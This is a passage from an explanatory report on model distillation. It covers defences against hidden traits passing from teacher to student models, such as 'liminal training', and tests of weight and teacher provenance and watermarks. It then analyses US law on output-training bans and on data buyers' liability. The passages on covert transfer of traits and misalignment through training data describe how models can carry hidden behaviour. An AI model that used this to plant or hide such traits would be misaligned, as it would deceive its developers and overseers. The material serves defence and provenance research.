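A buyer that finds nothing, or cannot afford to look, can still try to limit what the student acquires. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose "liminal training", which penalises the student for moving away from its base model early in training. At each step, it minimises

ordinary training loss + λ × D(base, student)

where D measures the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities. The weight λ stays at 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The method needs no knowledge of the trait, but it takes extra computation because the base model must also process every answer.

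The tests covered five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The first column below shows how many percentage points the students' average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose when they trained on number lists. The other two columns come from students trained on worked mathematics problems.

| Training | Animal preference, number lists | Animal preference, mathematics | Gain in mathematics accuracy |
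|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data | 0.03 | −0.17 | 25.2 |
| Biased data, ordinary training | 3.0 | 3.32 | 23.0 |
| Biased data, liminal training | 0.2 | 0.85 | 22.2 |

The averages combine very different results. In Gemma, liminal training reduced the rise in preference from 13.3 to 4.1 points on the mathematics data, which is still a substantial effect. In Llama, it lowered mathematics accuracy by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts, freezing some of the model's layers and stopping training early were all less reliable.

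The timing of the penalty mattered. In another experiment, the teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the researchers checked whether the student answered English questions in French. After ordinary training, it did 74.6 percent of the time on average. Liminal training kept the figure at 5.5 percent, the same as before training, while a penalty applied only in the last pass left it at 39.1 percent. But accuracy in mathematics was lower with liminal training, at 51.8 percent compared with 59.1.

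Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably make misalignment pass to their student models, so they have no evidence on whether the method would stop it. Liu and colleagues reduced misaligned answers by penalizing drift, which is encouraging, but theirs is a different method. Neither approach corrects a fault that the base model already has, and a penalty for drifting from the base model could help preserve one.

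### Testing whether two models share weights

When records are missing, the easiest ancestry question to answer is whether one model contains weights from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests for people who can download both models.

Each layer of a language model contains many hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. If two developers train models from separate random starts, there is no reason to expect the tenth unit in one to resemble the tenth unit in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so a derived model keeps its parent's order.

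In the simplest version, the tester shuffles the order of one model's units 99 times and measures the distance to the other model after each shuffle. If the unshuffled model is closer than all 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1 in 100, meaning that unrelated models would have a 1 in 100 chance of matching at least this strongly. A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models.

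Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and several of its derivatives, including one trained on a further 750 billion tokens, the faster version gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. The tester sets the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold. At 1 percent, the test would flag about one unrelated pair in 100.

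This guarantee depends on assumptions about training, and a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the exact test by reordering the units after training. Zhu and colleagues built a second test to address this, which also works on models with different designs. It still detected a Llama 2 derivative after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like proper p-values, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they always will.

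Neither test can show that one model was distilled from another. A student model that starts from its own random parameters and learns from its teacher's text shares no weights with the teacher, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent.

If the weights are secret, a tester has to rely on outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often a model and its suspected parent give the same next token for the same prompts. It then checks whether they agree significantly more often than the suspected parent does with control models that other developers built independently. The controls have to be similar in purpose, because two French-language programming models may agree often without being related.

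*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests of whether a model or a piece of text is independent of a given developer's model. The tests use the order in which the developer trained its model on the data, which it may not want to disclose. The paper suggests revealing only part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a large amount of text from the other party or retraining several models.

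### Identifying a student's teacher

Distillation leaves weaker evidence than copying weights does. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained small student models on text from five possible teachers and tried to match each student to its teacher. Simple similarity of wording was almost useless. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech identified the right teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This method can only choose from a fixed list of candidates, as can the one in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which selects the candidate whose outputs best match the student's.

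Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, obtained much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. One of them works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation. For each candidate teacher, they calculated

score = loss of earlier version − loss of student

on text that the teacher wrote. A high score means that the student has become better at predicting this teacher's text. If the loss fell from 1.2 to 0.8 on one teacher's text and from 1.1 to 0.9 on another's, for example, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the first would be the likelier teacher.

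When the list of candidates contained the true teacher, the method identified it for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released students of that model. Unusual instructions to the teacher reduced accuracy, to 50 percent in one set of tests.

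In a real dispute, the true teacher may not be on the list of candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a rule that names a teacher only if its lead over the runner-up is significantly above a threshold on two different sets of prompts. They set the threshold using other students with known teachers, then tested the rule with the true teacher on the list and again with that teacher removed.

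| True teacher | Correctly detected | Wrong teacher named after removal, familiar teacher | Wrong teacher named after removal, unfamiliar teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All three | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Not tested |

Across the first three teachers, the false-negative rate was 32 percent. The false-positive rate was zero for familiar teachers (those whose other students helped to set the threshold) and 26 percent for unfamiliar ones. The zero is uncertain, because a test with a true error rate of 15 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 19 independent cases.

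Suppose a tester examines 100 students of unfamiliar teachers and has the true teacher on the list for half of them. At the higher error rate, the test would name the correct teacher for about 34 students and a wrong one for about 13, so more than a quarter of its identifications would be false.

The method also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, accuracy on the public students fell from 100 percent to zero. With many closed models, customers see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. The tester must also have the probabilities the student gives to each token and a suitable earlier version of the student.

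Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models of unknown ancestry. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but they treat this as a preliminary finding. The candidate teachers may have learned from one another, and a developer may use several teachers at different stages.

### Watermarks that leave a trace

A model provider can prepare for a later test by watermarking its output. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key to select a new set of favoured tokens from the possible next tokens at each position, and makes the model choose those tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens.

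*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up some of the watermark's bias toward certain tokens. For an open-weight student, the paper reported detecting this trace with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. A small trace is enough because the tester can count many tokens. Suppose the watermark favours half of all tokens. An unrelated model should then choose those tokens about 50 percent of the time. If a suspected student chose them 51 percent of the time over 100,000 independent tokens, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in a billion.

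As with the weight tests, the tester chooses the false-positive rate. The false-negative rate depends on the strength of the watermark, the share of the training data that is watermarked, and what the developer does with the text. Rawat and colleagues cite later work showing that downstream training can often weaken or remove watermarks. They also point out that the method requires control of the teacher, so it can't help a buyer whose seller used an unwatermarked model. A missing trace therefore doesn't prove that a student never learned from the provider's model.

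### Evidence in the invented case

In the open-weight version, a weight test could show convincingly that the buyer's model descends from the open base, which would help the base model's developer enforce its licence. The test would not explain the harmful advice, because the buyer already accepts that it used the base.

The buyer should first ask the base model the same questions. If it gives harmful advice as often as the product does, the seller's data are an unlikely cause. If it does so less often, the buyer can retrain the product several times with and without the 50,000 solutions, keeping everything else the same. A consistent difference like the one in the 765-answer example would be good evidence that the solutions contributed to the harm. It would not show whether the seller knew of the fault, or whether the trait passed through a hidden signal or something visible in the text.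 Using SALVE on the solutions could help check for a hidden signal, but SALVE was less reliable in the setting that more closely resembles a seller's fine-tuned teacher.

In the closed-teacher version, the provider might want to prove that the seller used its model. The buyer's open-weight base model would serve as the earlier version in Rawat and colleagues' test. But if the provider hides its model's reasoning, the solutions contain only the visible answers. The nearest case in their experiments is Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model. They detected only one of its seven students. A watermark would give the provider a stronger test, which it could run directly on the seller's dataset if it obtained a copy.

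Even a clear match would show only that text from the provider's model, or from a closely related model, probably reached the buyer's model. It would not show who generated the text, which terms that person had accepted or whether the buyer knew where it came from. The provider would still need account logs, invoices or other records to connect the text to the seller.

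## Terms of service that ban training on a model's outputs

A model provider that traces a dataset to one of its customers still has to show that the customer broke an enforceable promise. That promise is usually an output-training ban, a term of service that forbids customers to train other models, or just competing ones, on a model's output. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have such a ban. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether one binds a customer who distilled the model.

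### What the terms forbid

Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI gives customers ownership of the output but forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It makes two exceptions. Customers may train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, provided they don't distribute or sell it, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. The January 2026 version still has the provisions on ownership, arbitration and liability, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by the monitoring service ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which applies to individuals, bans competing models without those exceptions and also prohibits automatic extraction of output. A seller who uses scripts to collect output through free personal accounts therefore breaks the terms before anyone trains on it.

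Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibits customers from using Anthropic's services to build a competing product, including by training competing models, without the company's express approval. Customers own the output, but Anthropic transfers its own rights in it only to customers who comply with the terms.

Google has two overlapping bans. The one in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) covers only models that compete with its developer services, such as the Gemini API, but its general terms list using its AI-generated content to develop any machine learning model as a form of abuse (Google, 2026). The service-specific terms prevail if the two conflict. Where both apply, it is debatable whether they conflict, since a developer can obey both by not training any model on Google's outputs.

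xAI, which now contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), has the broadest ban for business customers. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), they own the output but may not train any AI system on it, competing or not, unless their order form allows it.

| Terms | Owner of the output | Training the provider bans | Sale of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Customer | Competing models, with two exceptions | No general rule |
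| OpenAI, consumer | User | Competing models | No general rule |
| Anthropic, business | Customer | Competing models, unless Anthropic approves | No general rule, but no helping others to train competing models |
| Google, Gemini API | Google claims no ownership | Competing models | Ban on reselling answers based on Google Search |
| SpaceXSI, business | Customer | All AI systems, unless the order form allows it | No general rule, but no letting others train on output |

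A data seller may not train any models itself, so whether it breaks a provider's terms can depend on whether those terms cover training by others. SpaceXSI's customers promise not to let any third party train on the output, which plainly covers selling it as training data. Anthropic's customers promise not to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. OpenAI's business customers promise that they and their end users will not use output to develop a competing model. End users are people who use the service through the customer's account or application, so the buyer of a finished dataset is not one. OpenAI could argue that generating text for someone else's training run counts as using output to develop a model, but the seller would have a plausible defence.

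Some terms for specific products or features do restrict the sale of outputs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbids distributing ChatGPT's voice output as standalone recordings. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbids customers from disclosing a preview product's output to third parties without permission, although it exempts some listed models.

### How the wording has changed

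In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) already banned using output to develop models that compete with the company. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) included the two exceptions by November of that year. Anthropic's training ban has also changed little, though Anthropic did not mention reselling its services in an earlier version.

Google's ban has narrowed since 2023, while xAI's ban for business customers has widened. Google's 2023 generative AI terms forbade using the services to develop any machine learning models, which is broader than the current Gemini API wording. Google Cloud's May 2023 preview terms covered only models that competed with its cloud platform. xAI's *Terms of Service* once barred business customers from building competing products and distilling the model's behaviour, but SpaceXSI now bans all training on output. For consumers, xAI at one point prohibited reselling any output,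 and a later version of the terms still banned competing models. SpaceXSI's current consumer terms leave prohibited uses to a separate policy.

A provider needs to establish which version of its terms the customer accepted and when the customer generated the data. Anthropic, for example, does not apply changes to its terms retroactively.

### Suing for breach of contract

Breach of contract is the most direct claim against a customer. American courts generally enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a clearly labelled button, but are more reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that a visitor could miss. API customers need an account, so a provider can usually show that they agreed to its terms. Scrapers of public websites may never have agreed to any terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit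 collecting public data while logged out.

Establishing who the customer was can be hard. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The laboratories allegedly used proxy services, one of which ran tens of thousands of accounts at once. Anthropic would have to connect the accounts to a laboratory or sue the proxy services.

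The provider also has to prove its loss. It might claim the price of a licence the customer should have bought, or profits lost to the rival model, but both are hard to calculate when the rival trained on many other sources. A software case shows that large awards are possible. World Programming bought a learning edition of SAS Institute's statistical software and used it to build a competing product, in breach of the licence. A jury awarded SAS about $26 million, which the trial judge tripled under a state unfair trade practices law, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2017. But the jury had also found fraud, and World Programming's product ran programs written for SAS's software, which made lost customers easier to identify.

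Some providers have limited what they can recover. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits for both sides and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the seller in the invented case pays $15 per million tokens and each of the 50,000 solutions takes 2,000 tokens. Generating them then costs $1,500. If the seller bought nothing else that year, Anthropic could recover at most $1,500 under the contract, even though the dataset sold for $400,000.

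OpenAI's business agreement lets the company claim lost profits when a customer breaks the training ban, but the 12-month cap still applies unless the customer was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. Deliberate distillation may well count as wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI's cap has a similar exception. Anthropic's has none for wilful misconduct, and California law may not supply one. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that parties cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. Anthropic would therefore need to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud in opening the accounts, to recover more than its cap allows.

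An injunction may be more useful to a provider than damages, since it could stop the customer from generating or selling more data. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to seek one in court but send most other disputes to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so a provider may already have won or lost a distillation claim without the public knowing. SpaceXSI sends its business disputes to courts in Texas, where a ruling would be easier to find.

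### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A customer might reply that federal copyright law pre-empts (displaces) the provider's claim under state contract law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts a state claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and is based on a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to control copying.

In *ML Genius v. Google*, the website Genius claimed that Google had breached the site's terms, which prohibited commercial copying, by displaying song lyrics copied from its pages. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, held that copyright law pre-empted the contract claim because Genius was in substance trying to control copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The appeals court ruled by summary order, which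 does not bind later courts.

*X Corp. v. Bright Data* involved a company that collected public posts from X and sold them. In 2024, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed X's claims over the scraping and sale of the data. Alsup reasoned that X could not use state law to build a private copyright system over posts that its users owned. He later let X pursue narrower claims that the scraping had impaired its servers.

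An output-training ban has the same weakness, because the provider gives up ownership of the text and then restricts how others use it. But the restriction is different, since an OpenAI customer may copy, publish and sell the output and promises only not to develop competing models with it. Copyright gives its owner no general right to prevent competition, so the promise arguably goes beyond copyright. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) supports this reading. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties.

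This argument is stronger for a ban on training competing models than for SpaceXSI's ban on all training, which comes closer to controlling every use of the text. It is also unsettled whether Section 301 covers text without a human author. If it doesn't, the section gives the customer no defence, although the broader reasoning in *X Corp.* might still apply. The provider probably has the better case against a customer who knowingly accepted a ban on competing models.

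### Claims that do not depend on the contract

A copyright infringement claim is of little use to the provider. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a copyrightable work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that writing prompts does not generally make someone the author of the result. OpenAI and SpaceXSI assign any rights they have in the output to the customer. Anthropic might argue that a customer who breached its terms never received the assignment, but that helps only if a copyright exists. Human-written material that reappears in the output may be under copyright, but the provider usually doesn't own it.

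Trade secret law is a better fit for what a distiller takes, since a provider keeps its model's weights and training methods secret. But the provider sends the output to the customer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI classify that output as the customer's confidential information. Federal law also treats reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out its secrets, as a lawful way to learn them. A provider could argue that its terms forbid reverse engineering, but courts may not accept that an ordinary breach of contract makes the method improper.

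*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives providers some support for a trade secret claim. Compulife sold access to insurance quotes that anyone could request one at a time, and a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriation of the underlying database, even though each quote was public. A provider would have to show that a set of answers similarly exposes a secret. This would be easier if a customer had used deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning than if it had only collected ordinary answers.

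The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-misuse law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that this was not a crime under the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. A paying customer who trains on a model's outputs is in much the same position as the officer.

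A provider can more easily pursue someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they return under a false name after it has closed their account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a written demand to stop. The Supreme Court in *Van Buren* (2021) expressly left open whether limits on access can come from a contract or must be technical. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described would therefore be a stronger basis for a claim than the training itself.

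No court appears to have ruled against distillation on any of these claims. Lichtenberg reported that, as of late February 2026, Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three laboratories. It had cut off known access points and was urging the US government to tighten export controls. A company can block accounts without proving loss, and blocking works even when the account holder is outside the reach of an American court. State measures against distillation raise separate questions, as do claims against buyers who never accepted the terms.

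### Should providers be able to ban training?

Providers defend the bans partly as a way to recover research costs. A developer spends heavily on experiments and training before it can sell any outputs, while a distiller pays only for the outputs it needs. If rivals can come close to a leading model's performance this way, developers have less reason to fund the original research. Critics can reply that distillers pay the advertised price and that a leading developer still profits from being first. No one knows how much research the bans protect, since widespread distillation has taken place despite them.

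The other main defence of these bans is that a student model may gain much of the teacher's ability without learning to refuse dangerous requests, since a set of mathematics and programming answers contains few such refusals. But a buyer can add its own safety training, and an output-training ban applies whether or not it does. The ban also doesn't stop anyone from removing the safeguards of an open-weight model, whose licence is a separate matter.

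The first objection to these bans is that they restrict competition. Customers pay for text and are told they own it, but cannot use it to compete with the provider. Switching providers doesn't help, because the leading ones have similar terms. Providers can answer that competitors may still use open-weight teachers, hire experts or negotiate permission, though a company has little reason to grant permission to a serious rival. California generally voids contracts that restrain someone from doing business, but in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) its Supreme Court held that a restraint between businesses is valid unless it harms competition more than it helps. Under that test, a ban limited to close competitors is easier to defend than SpaceXSI's, which would stop a hospital from training an internal program to sort letters.

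Bans can also obstruct research. The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca limited it to academic use, partly because of OpenAI's ban on competing models. Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano. That model hardly competes with OpenAI, but SpaceXSI's business terms would require permission for the same experiment with one of its models as the teacher. Providers can grant permission and may have little interest in suing academics, but researchers then depend on the company whose models they are testing.

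Critics also accuse providers of inconsistency. Lichtenberg notes that when Anthropic complained about the Chinese laboratories, commentators pointed to its own disputes over training data. These include a suit over scraping Reddit and a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. The settlement paid around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. The terms are also one-sided. OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and Google uses prompts and answers from its unpaid developer services in most countries to improve its machine learning. Neither company lets those users train a competing model on the answers.

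Providers can reply that a distiller has broken a contract, while most authors and websites never had one with the developer that trained on their work. They can also cite Alsup's 2025 ruling in the authors' case that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated ones was not. These replies answer only part of the objection, because they fail where a developer ignored a website's own terms against scraping. A provider that calls such terms unenforceable will find it hard to defend its own. Anthropic itself calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", so the remaining dispute is over whose permission a developer needs.

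### Effect on hidden traits

A ban on training on a model's outputs mostly restricts distillation between companies. Their closed models rarely share a base model, so hidden traits tend to transfer only weakly through the outputs. Enforcing a ban could still prevent some harm, because a model can also learn bias that is expressed openly in ordinary prose.

The bans largely do not restrict distillation between models that share a base. A developer can use one of its own models to teach another, as DeepSeek does. OpenAI's exception for fine-tuning also lets a customer generate data with an OpenAI model and train the same model on it, which can meet the main condition for subliminal learning, a shared base.

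A ban could even increase the risk in purchased data. If the seller in the invented case obeys the closed model's terms, it may switch to an open-weight teacher from the same family as the buyer's model. The closed model's provider would then have no claim, but the teacher and the student would share a base. A seller that ignores the ban has a reason to hide which teacher it used, and the buyer then cannot tell whether the two models are related.

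## Whether a buyer answers for how the data was obtained

An output-training ban is a contract term, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so a data buyer that never accepted the teacher's terms can't breach them. The buyer is in much the same position as someone who finds a copy of the software in the street, an example the appeals court gave in *ProCD*. The licence would not bind the finder, but copyright law would still limit what the finder could copy.

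The contract might still bind the buyer in two ways. First, the buyer may have its own account with the same provider. However, OpenAI's terms define output as what a customer receives in response to its own input, which would probably not cover text that another customer generated. Second, the seller may have acted as the buyer's agent. If an agent makes an authorised contract for a principal it doesn't name, the principal is generally a party too. A firm that makes a dataset at its own risk and then sells it is not normally an agent, but one that opens accounts on the buyer's instructions might be.

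### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The closest decided case concerns training data that people wrote. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

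Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions, a legal research contractor with access to Westlaw. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, rated by how well they answered it. LegalEase and a subcontractor used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and for a time LegalEase used a bot to scrape text. In its guide, LegalEase told the lawyers who wrote the memos not to paste in headnotes directly, but many of the questions closely followed the headnotes.

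Thomson Reuters sued Ross for copyright infringement and for inducing LegalEase to break its contract with Westlaw. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a federal trial court in Delaware, at first left most of the copyright dispute to a jury (Bibas, 2023, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*), but he reconsidered shortly before the trial. In February 2025, he held that Ross had infringed the copyrights in 2,243 headnotes, a number equal to about 9 percent of the memos it bought (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). A jury still had to decide whether any of those copyrights had expired. He also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

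The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) concluded that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. Ross's use of them was not fair, the opinion held, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had argued that it only trained on the headnotes and never showed them to users. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

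Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She also noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Developers of language models can therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to face that argument soon. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling on fair use and on merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

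The court did not have to decide when a buyer answers for its supplier's copying, which is the case's most important limit for data buyers. According to a footnote, Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase and the subcontractor did, or that they had copied headnotes. Ross had also commissioned the memos, so the case offers little guidance on a buyer that picks a finished dataset from a catalogue.

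The claim about LegalEase's contract remains undecided. Thomson Reuters alleged that Ross induced LegalEase to break Westlaw's terms through automated scraping and password sharing, according to Skadden's *In AI Training Case Brought by Thomson Reuters, Court Denies Summary Judgment* (2023). In 2023, Bibas held that federal copyright law pre-empted one such claim and left the other two to a jury, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Fair Use Question Goes to Trial in AI Copyright Lawsuit* reports. An account on Xira of the 2025 ruling lists interference with contract among the issues awaiting trial, and the 2026 appeal covered only originality and fair use.

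Rules against scraping and password sharing control how a customer uses an account. They are probably safer from pre-emption than rules about what the customer may do with the text, because those rules are closer to copyright. A model provider that sues a data buyer over a ban on training on its model's output would be relying on a rule about what may be done with the text.

### Copyright infringement

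A buyer can infringe copyright without knowing that anyone has copied anything. Thomson Reuters based its direct infringement claim on copies that Ross itself made when it stored the memos on its servers, loaded them into its training software and made further copies on employees' computers. Judge Bibas accepted in 2023 that even hosting a file on a server counts as copying, but Ross's copies could infringe only if the memos themselves copied protected text.

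Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had contributed to LegalEase's infringement, a claim that requires knowledge. Bibas held that it was not enough for Ross to know that LegalEase used Westlaw, or even to encourage that use. LegalEase's breach of its licence also did not automatically make its work on Westlaw an infringement.

Innocence can reduce the damages but doesn't remove liability. If the owner registered the work in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect a problem. Bibas refused Ross any reduction because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice. A buyer of synthetic data may never see a notice, but a court might still refuse the reduction. In *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010), a federal appeals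 court refused it to someone who had shared music files as a teenager, because the published recordings carried notices.

The main obstacle to a copyright claim against a buyer of synthetic data is that someone has to own a copyright in the text. The model's provider usually doesn't, but a textbook publisher could have a claim if the model reproduced passages from its book. The buyer could still argue fair use.

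### Inducing a breach of contract

The provider can more plausibly accuse the buyer of inducing the seller to break the provider's terms. In California, the provider must prove that it had a valid contract with the seller, that the buyer knew of the contract and acted to bring about a breach, and that the breach happened and caused a loss. For intent, it is enough that the buyer knew a breach was substantially certain to follow, even if it did not want one.

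If the seller generated the dataset before it met the buyer, the purchase can't have caused any breach of contract involved in generating it. The sale might be a separate breach under terms such as SpaceXSI's, which forbid letting others train on output. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a buyer that merely accepts a seller's offer, without persuading it to break a contract, has not induced a breach, even if the buyer knows the seller will commit one. A buyer that commissions a dataset, or orders more of one it knows was generated in breach of contract, is in a weaker position because its order leads to new breaches.

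Courts may treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a manufacturer copied a deep fryer bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this amounted to knowledge, because the manufacturer believed there was a high probability of a patent and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness or negligence would not have been enough. A court that applied the same test to a data buyer might not treat a simple failure to ask as knowledge, but telling the seller to keep the model's name out of the paperwork would be much stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance.

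If the provider proves inducement, it may be able to recover more from the buyer than from the seller. Anthropic's terms would limit the provider's contract damages against the seller in the earlier example to $1,500. The buyer did not sign those terms, so it probably couldn't rely on the cap. The buyer also never agreed to arbitration, so the dispute would probably be heard in open court.

### Trade secrets

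Federal trade secret law has a lower knowledge requirement than inducement does. It covers anyone who acquires or uses a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft or fraud. A buyer that was innocent at purchase can therefore become liable if it keeps using the data after a convincing warning from the provider.

In exceptional circumstances, courts can let a buyer that learned of the problem too late continue using the secret in return for a reasonable royalty. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most state laws are based, gives the example of someone who substantially changed their position before they had reason to know of the problem. A developer that had already built a product around the trained model could make this argument.

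All of this depends on the dataset containing a trade secret. Records of a model's normally hidden reasoning are more likely to contain one than ordinary answers are. A buyer offered such records would have reason to ask how the seller got them.

### Orders to delete a model

Losing the model may matter more to a developer than paying damages. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required several companies to delete models or algorithms built with wrongly obtained data.

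| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | The data and any algorithms derived even partly from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Certain photos and face data, and models built with users' photos |
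| WW International | 2022 | Collecting children's data in a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Unfair use of face recognition on shoppers | Images and any algorithms developed from them |

Cambridge Analytica comes closest to being a data buyer, because an outside researcher's app collected the Facebook data for it. But the FTC accused the company of taking part in the deception, not merely of receiving the data. The Rite Aid order reached further down the chain of recipients by requiring Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them, but it did not bind those third parties.

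These orders are a weak precedent for a dispute over distillation. Most were settlements, and Cambridge Analytica did not contest its order, so no court had to decide whether deletion was justified. The orders also protected people whose personal data a company had misused. A model provider can't sue under the FTC Act, and none of the four cases involved a ban on training with a model's outputs.

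A private claimant would need to ask a court for a similar order. The Copyright Act allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. A trained model might fall into either category if it can reproduce the protected text, but no American court appears to have ordered a language model destroyed on this basis. *The New York Times* has asked for such an order in its suit against OpenAI. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated files but not its models. Trade secret law lets a court order steps to protect a secret, which could include deletion.

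How much training a developer must repeat after deletion depends on when it used the data. In the invented case, the buyer could return to its open-weight base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the 50,000 solutions. A developer that had included them in the first round of training would have to train its model again from the beginning.

### Three buyers in the invented case

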